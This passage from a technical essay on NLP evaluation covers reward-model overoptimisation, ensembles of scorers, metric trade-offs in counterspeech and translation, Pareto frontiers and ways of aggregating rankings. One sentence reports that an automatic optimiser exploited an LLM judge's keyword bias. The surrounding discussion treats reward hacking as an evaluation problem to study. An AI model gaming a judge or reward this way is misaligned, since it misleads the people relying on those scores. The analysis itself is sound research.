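CoARL's training included a penalty for moving away from the starting model. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, such a penalty had the same effect on true reward as stopping training early. It didn't produce a better model at any given distance from the starting model, although they caution that this may depend on the training settings. A penalty aimed at one known weakness can also leave others uncorrected. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, correcting for length did not eliminate over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

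**Ensembles.** Averaging several scorers cancels errors that they don't share. In the best-of-100 example with half the error variance in common, five scorers would raise the chosen text's quality from 1.77 to 1.98. Adding more scorers could not raise it above 2.05, whereas a perfect scorer would reach 2.51. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a related result for training: with n unbiased scorers, the gap to the best achievable reward shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, but if the scorers share a bias, the model ends up optimising the biased average. Similarly, in experiments reviewed in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), cautious ways of combining scores substantially reduced over-optimisation, but there were some failures that no scorer in the ensemble detected.

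**Held-out judges.** Using many metrics helps more than switching to a single one. Pombal and colleagues trained a program to predict COMET's score from other metrics, using translations that COMET had not selected. This raised agreement with people from 0.678 to 0.685 on comparisons with strong systems but made no difference over all systems. The best of several variants used only metrics that compare a translation with a reference, and it reached 0.866 over all systems, compared with 0.828 for COMET. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) takes the simpler precaution of selecting translations with one metric and evaluating them with five others, plus human ratings for one language pair.

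Developers can periodically collect new human preferences during training and retrain the reward model on them. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same distance into k rounds would add β × d × log k to the true reward. With the invented values above and d = 5, four rounds would raise the true reward from 3.4 to 4.8. They did not test this calculation, which assumes that α and β stay the same in every round.

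The checks also need fresh texts. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge whose developers adjusted its prompt until it matched human labels 80 per cent of the time on 15 test cases. On the full set of 54, the same prompt matched only 51.9 per cent. An automatic optimiser in the same project had also exploited the judge's bias towards certain keywords by rewriting another model's prompt to put them in every explanation.

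## How to read a trade-off between metrics

Suppose a new version of a counterspeech generator scores better on politeness and worse on argument quality. Politeness may weaken arguments, but there are three other common causes. One of the scorers may be sensitive to something irrelevant, such as length. Training may have optimized one score more strongly than the other. Or the changes may be noise. Developers have to choose between the two qualities only if the qualities really conflict. The other causes call for a better scorer, different reward weights or more data, respectively.

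### CoARL's three trade-offs

It helps to check that one score actually rose while the other fell before looking for a cause. Hengle and colleagues describe three such trade-offs after retraining CoARL without one of its rewards. They infer from the first that some replies might persuade without directly opposing the hate speech, and from the other two that good arguments or effective replies might contain offensive language. The table compares each claim with two baselines.

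| Reward removed | Claimed effect on the other scores | Change from the full model | Change from the model without reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stance | Quality rises | 0.824 → 0.815 | 0.815 → 0.815 |
| Quality | Toxicity falls slightly | 0.067 → 0.076 | 0.101 → 0.076 |
| Toxicity | Stance improves slightly | −0.130 → −0.130 | −0.112 → −0.130 |
| Toxicity | Quality rises slightly | 0.824 → 0.823 | 0.815 → 0.823 |

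None of the claimed effects appears in the comparison with the full model. Quality fell and toxicity rose, the opposite of what was claimed, and removing the toxicity reward left the other two scores almost unchanged.

The second and third claims have the right direction if the baseline is the model without reinforcement learning. Perhaps Hengle and colleagues had this comparison in mind, but it shows the effect of the rewards that remained. The version without the quality reward still had a toxicity reward, which is enough to explain why its toxicity fell. The version without the toxicity reward still had rewards for stance and quality, and those are the scores that improved. Measuring the effect of removing a reward requires a comparison with the full model.

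The comparison with the full model doesn't rule out small trade-offs either. With the widest possible spread of scores, the margin of error for a difference in quality is about 0.020, so the true effect of removing the stance reward could be anywhere from a loss of 0.029 to a gain of 0.011.

The inferences could also be true of individual replies. Some persuasive replies surely don't oppose the message they answer, but averages can't show how many. One could start by counting the replies with a high quality score and a stance score above zero, then have people check whether the stance classifier scored them correctly.

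### Ruling out noise

Noise easily produces apparent trade-offs, especially in tables with many scores. Suppose two versions of a system are equally good and their scores differ only by chance. If the scorers' errors are independent, two scores will favour different versions half the time. With six scores, as in the CoARL table, at least one will disagree with the others 97 per cent of the time.

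Researchers can check whether a trade-off between two metrics is real by bootstrapping both changes together, which gives an interval for each change and shows how often one is positive while the other is negative. If the difference comes from training, they also need several training runs per version. If one score clearly rises but the fall in the other is uncertain, the result is an improvement with a possible drawback, which is a weaker finding than a trade-off.

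### Ruling out length and other irrelevant features

If one scorer gives long replies higher scores and another gives them lower scores, lengthening every reply will raise one score and lower the other. This may be why METEOR and ROUGE-L diverged when generators received retrieved facts. Comparing replies of equal length would show whether the two metrics still diverge.

Length can also hide a trade-off. Griebel and Underwood (2026), in *Fluency and Faithfulness in Human and Machine Literary Translation*, scored 130,486 paragraphs translated from 106 novels. Their fluency score measures how closely a paragraph's grammar resembles that of novels originally written in English. Their faithfulness score comes from COMET-KIWI, a trained metric that compares the translation with the source. The two scores had a Spearman correlation of only −0.037.

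Longer paragraphs tended to get lower scores on both measures, with correlations of −0.157 for fluency and −0.264 for faithfulness. This shared decline makes the scores appear to rise and fall together. A partial correlation removes it:

partial r = (r₁₂ − r₁₃ × r₂₃) / √[(1 − r₁₃²) × (1 − r₂₃²)]

Here 1 is fluency, 2 is faithfulness and 3 is length. The result is about −0.08, which is more than twice as strong as before but still accounts for less than 1 per cent of the variation in ranks. The sign also depended on the translator. The result was −0.078 for human translators, −0.051 for Google Translate and 0.013 for TranslateGemma, an open translation model.

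Other irrelevant factors can still affect scores after controlling for length. Griebel and Underwood suggest that COMET-KIWI may favour translations that stay close to the source's structure, so it could give lower scores to fluent rewording that preserves the meaning. Their fluency classifier was trained on novels published between 1800 and 1930, so it may give lower scores to good modern prose.

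Perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model, has a similar weakness. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of making models write about a chosen topic. Methods that altered a model's internal activations often succeeded only by making the text much less fluent, partly because it became repetitive. Repetition is predictable, so repetitive text can score as fluent on perplexity. An LLM judge was more useful, with fluency ratings that matched the researchers' own for 85 per cent of about 1,200 texts.

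Editing the text is often the simplest way to check whether a feature other than length affects a score. For example, deleting the concessions from GPT-4's replies would show whether they affect its stance score.

### Ruling out unequal training pressure

A trained model may give up one quality simply because the training signal for that quality was too weak. When training adds rewards together before normalising them, the rewards that vary most dominate. *ParetoSlider* (2026), which trains image generators on several rewards at once, extends this rule to unequal weights, with each reward's influence proportional to its weight times its standard deviation.

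Researchers can check a trade-off between metrics by equalising the rewards' influence and training the model again. Ichihara and colleagues did this with Sarashina, a small Japanese model that they trained to translate from English using rewards for accuracy and readability.

| Training | BLEURT (accuracy) | Readability | GPT-4o-mini's preference over the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 0.70 | 50.0% |
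| Rewards added as they were | 0.62 | 0.86 | 66.0% |
| Rewards standardised first | 0.69 | 0.76 | 76.8% |

In the third row, both scores are above their starting values, so the original model could become more readable without losing accuracy. The second row looks like a trade-off when read alone, because readability rose while accuracy fell. The two metrics may still conflict at higher scores, since no version combined an accuracy of 0.69 with a readability of 0.86.

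Logging each reward's contribution during training can reveal the problem sooner. The *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (2026) describes a document-reading model whose formatting reward became the largest influence within ten steps. The table reward's contribution halved, and table scores got worse.

But equal influence isn't always the right aim. Some of OCRia-1's rewards are penalties that are zero unless something goes wrong. Standardising these penalties gave them as much influence as the qualities they were meant to protect. A toxicity penalty for counterspeech would have the same problem if nearly all replies were already polite.

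### Accuracy and fluency in translation

A conflict between metrics is more likely to be real if it remains after these checks and people see it too. The best-studied possible example is in translation, where a version that keeps every detail of the original may sound unnatural.

In *Simpson's Paradox and the Accuracy-Fluency Tradeoff in Translation*, Lim, Vylomova and colleagues (2024) compared accuracy and fluency using expert ratings from WMT, which covered 11,219 source passages with about ten translations each. Across the whole collection, the two had a correlation of 0.39. Among translations of the same passage, which are the options a translator chooses between, most correlations were negative. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship reverses when the data are split into groups. The overall correlation is positive because some passages are easy to translate both accurately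 and fluently, while others are hard to translate well in either respect.

One example is the sentence "I issued you a refund of the book." A German translation that used the ordinary word for "gave" scored 23 out of 25 for accuracy and 25 for fluency. Another translation used the exact verb for "issued", but in a tense found mostly in formal writing, and scored 25 for accuracy and 23 for fluency.

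To check for noise, Lim and colleagues shuffled the pairing of accuracy and fluency scores within each passage. The real correlations differed significantly from the shuffled ones. A second collection of work, by trainee translators, also had mostly negative correlations within passages, but its overall correlation was close to zero (−0.09).

The apparent trade-off between accuracy and fluency may come partly from which translations were in the data. Lim and colleagues argue that translators choose among versions of nearly equal overall quality, and if the total is fixed, a version that gains accuracy must lose fluency. Such selection can create a negative correlation even between unrelated qualities. Counterspeech replies selected for a high combined reward could likewise appear to trade firmness against politeness, even if the generator had no difficulty producing both.

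Lim and colleagues also estimated accuracy and fluency with a translation model, and again found mostly negative correlations between them within passages. But the strength of a passage's trade-off by this method was almost uncorrelated with its strength in the human ratings (0.003 in one collection and 0.022 in the other). The evidence that accuracy and fluency generally trade off is therefore much stronger than the evidence about which passages require a choice between them.

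Flamich, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score*, approach the conflict mathematically. They define accuracy as closeness in meaning to the source or a reference, and naturalness as how hard it is to distinguish a system's output as a whole from text originally written in the target language. The best accuracy available at a given level of naturalness is then:

A(N) = the highest accuracy of any system whose naturalness is at least N

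They prove that A(N) never rises as N increases. This follows almost from the definition, because a stricter requirement leaves fewer systems to choose from, and it would hold even if the curve were flat. Under a further condition on how naturalness is measured, they prove that each additional gain in naturalness lowers accuracy by at least as much as the last. The case for an actual conflict rests on a separate argument. The most accurate translations depend on the source language, while natural English should be the same whatever language the text came from, so the two are very unlikely to coincide.

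The German sentence "Meine Lehrerin ist nett" is hard to translate into English both accurately and naturally. "My teacher is nice" is natural but omits that the teacher is a woman, while "My female teacher is nice" is accurate but awkward. The conflict disappears if the next sentence refers to the teacher as "she", so its severity depends on how much text the translator can use.

To estimate the curve, Flamich and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Flash write 1,024 German translations of each English sentence in a test set. They picked the best candidate under each of many weightings of accuracy and naturalness. As the weighting shifted, one average score rose and the other fell. They measured naturalness by perplexity, so dull or repetitive German may have counted as natural.

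Human ratings of the systems in WMT's 2024 competition support the same conclusion without relying on perplexity. Among the weaker systems, accuracy and fluency improved together. Among the strongest, especially for English–German and Japanese–Chinese, better accuracy tended to come with worse fluency. Unbabel's system, optimised for COMET, had high accuracy ratings but lost fluency. Flamich and colleagues conclude that no single score can represent both qualities, and that researchers should plot systems' accuracy against their fluency.

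### Later replies

Researchers usually validate a translation scorer by how well it agrees with a human total of accuracy and fluency errors. If the systems in the test differ mainly in accuracy, that total mostly reflects accuracy, and scorers that detect accuracy errors well rank higher. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025) reports that WMT's test data and most popular metrics favor accuracy over fluency.

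Shayegh and Kazemi (2026), in *Mind Which Bird You Favour*, measure the balance as:

β = variance of accuracy / (variance of accuracy + variance of fluency)

If the systems' accuracy scores have a standard deviation of 2 and their fluency scores have a standard deviation of 1, β is 4/5. Shayegh and Kazemi change this balance by giving some systems more weight than others. This changed the order of several versions of two leading metrics on the 2023 Chinese–English data, but hardly changed the order on the 2024 English–German data. They treat the right balance as a choice for the user, since technical and literary translation have different needs. Even with the balance fixed, the rankings remain sensitive to which systems are in the test.

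*Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses the simplest remedy, asking for separate accuracy and fluency scores from 0 to 100. Counterspeech evaluations could likewise score opposition and politeness separately.

### Dominance and frontiers

Some systems are easy to compare even when no single score is enough. One system Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. The systems that no other system dominates form the Pareto frontier.

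The rewriting system by Ziegenbein and colleagues illustrates how to read a trade-off between metrics, because people rated every version for both appropriateness and similarity to the original argument.

| Version | Appropriateness | Similarity | Dominated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| More weight on similarity | 2.70 | 4.75 | None |
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.22 | 4.17 | None |
| Equal weights | 3.15 | 3.38 | The version before reinforcement learning, human rewrites |
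| More weight on appropriateness | 3.50 | 2.96 | Human rewrites |
| Appropriateness only | 3.77 | 2.65 | None |
| Human rewrites | 3.60 | 3.48 | None |

These two ratings give no reason to choose the version with equal weights, because the model scored higher on both before reinforcement learning. Among the other four model versions, similarity falls steadily as appropriateness rises. All four would be on the frontier without the human rewrites. But the human rewrites beat one of them on both ratings, so part of the trade-off came from the model's limits. A frontier describes only the systems tested, so a better system can move it.

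Ziegenbein and colleagues could trace this trade-off because they trained several versions of one system. Most tables report a single point per system, which doesn't show how that system trades one metric for another. A different prompt or sampling temperature (the setting that controls how random the output is) might move that point a long way. *Generative Frontiers* (2026) describes language models whose rankings seemed to contradict one another because researchers had tested them at different points along the same curve. The paper recommends varying the temperature and comparing models at settings where they have the same score on one metric. For counterspeech, this could mean comparing the opposition scores of two generators at the same level of toxicity.

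Even a full frontier of average scores can mislead. *Simple Diffusion Language Models Are More Effective Few-Step Generators Than Reported* (2026) proves that any point on a frontier of two such averages can come from a generator with at most two different outputs. Two well-chosen texts are enough because a generator's average score is just the average of its outputs' scores, weighted by how often each output appears. CoARL's toxicity scorer and the quality scorer in its reward formula both receive only the reply. Two stock replies, repeated under every hateful message, could therefore match the best possible pair of averages on those scorers. Comparing a system's replies with one another would reveal the repetition.

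### One table, several winners

CoARL does at least as well as seven of the other eleven systems in its table on all six scores, and better on at least one. Each of the four GPT rows is better than CoARL on at least one score and worse on at least one other, so choosing among those five requires a way to combine the scores. The calculations below weight stance, quality and low toxicity equally.

| Method | CoARL | GPT-3.5, few-shot | GPT-4, few-shot |
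|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, with stance rescaled to 0–1 (higher is better) | 0.774 | **0.798** | 0.756 |
| Average rank among all twelve systems (lower) | **3.67** | 4.00 | 5.33 |
| Average rank among these three (lower) | 2.33 | **1.67** | 2.00 |
| Each score stretched to 0–1 over all twelve (higher) | 0.81 | **0.87** | 0.58 |
| Each score stretched to 0–1 over these three (higher) | 0.33 | **0.71** | 0.45 |

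Few-shot GPT-3.5 scores higher than CoARL on the average in the first row, which Hengle and colleagues describe as CoARL's training reward. CoARL would score higher only if stance carried more than 57 per cent of the total weight, with the other two scores splitting the rest equally.

CoARL has the best average rank among all twelve systems. On stance, five systems lie between it and GPT-3.5, so GPT-3.5 ranks seventh. CoARL dominates all five, so nobody choosing on these scores would pick them, but including them changes which system wins overall. Removing only the four FLAN-T5 variants puts GPT-3.5 first. When the comparison includes only three systems, CoARL ranks last, although its scores are the same.

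Rescaling the scores similarly affects second place. CoARL's toxicity of 0.067 looks good beside FLAN-T5's 0.321 when all twelve systems are compared, but when only three are compared it is the worst value and is rescaled to 0. But without rescaling, the metric with the largest range can decide the result, as *What are the best systems?* (2022) warns.

These reversals are an old problem in voting theory. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treats scores as voters and systems as candidates. Arrow's theorem shows that no method of combining rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions for every possible set of votes. One condition is that the order of two candidates shouldn't depend on a third, and average rank violates it. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022) reports that on one language-understanding benchmark, three voting rules put the human baseline first, while a fourth tied it with a system called ERNIE.

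Comparing systems two at a time and counting which wins on more scores keeps the other systems from affecting the result. By this rule, few-shot GPT-3.5 beats every other system in the CoARL table on at least two of the three scores. But these comparisons can form a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) adds that a plain average is among the easiest methods to manipulate, because large gains on a few tasks may be enough to change which system ranks first.

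None of these methods can correct an inaccurate score. If the stance classifier misclassifies GPT-4's courteous wording, every row in the table above is unfair to GPT-4. A combined score is therefore most useful when its weights reflect a stated purpose and the separate scores appear beside it.

### Reporting a trade-off

To judge a trade-off, a reader needs to know the size and margin of error of both changes, the baseline, and which scores were also used as training rewards. For CoARL, a report might read: "Compared with the full model, removing the toxicity reward raised toxicity by 0.040 (margin of error at most 0.014) and changed quality by −0.001 (margin of error at most 0.020). Both scorers, or close copies of them, also supplied training rewards. The margins account for the choice of test replies but not for differences between training runs." These results show a clear benefit from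 the toxicity reward and no detectable loss of quality.

If the result is a frontier, the report should include several settings for each system, what changed between them, and the systems' typical reply lengths. Without the lengths, readers can't judge whether length explains the trade-off.

People should rate the versions at both ends of the trade-off, with a separate question for each quality. If they rate only the quality that appears to suffer, the supposed gain goes unchecked. Human ratings can also reveal a loss that the automatic scores miss. In *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO* (2026), a model learned to rewrite texts to make them harder to translate. By the automatic scores, the rewrites were about as natural as the originals or slightly more so. Human raters found them 7.1 points less natural on a 100-point scale, alongside a 15.2-point drop in translation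 quality.
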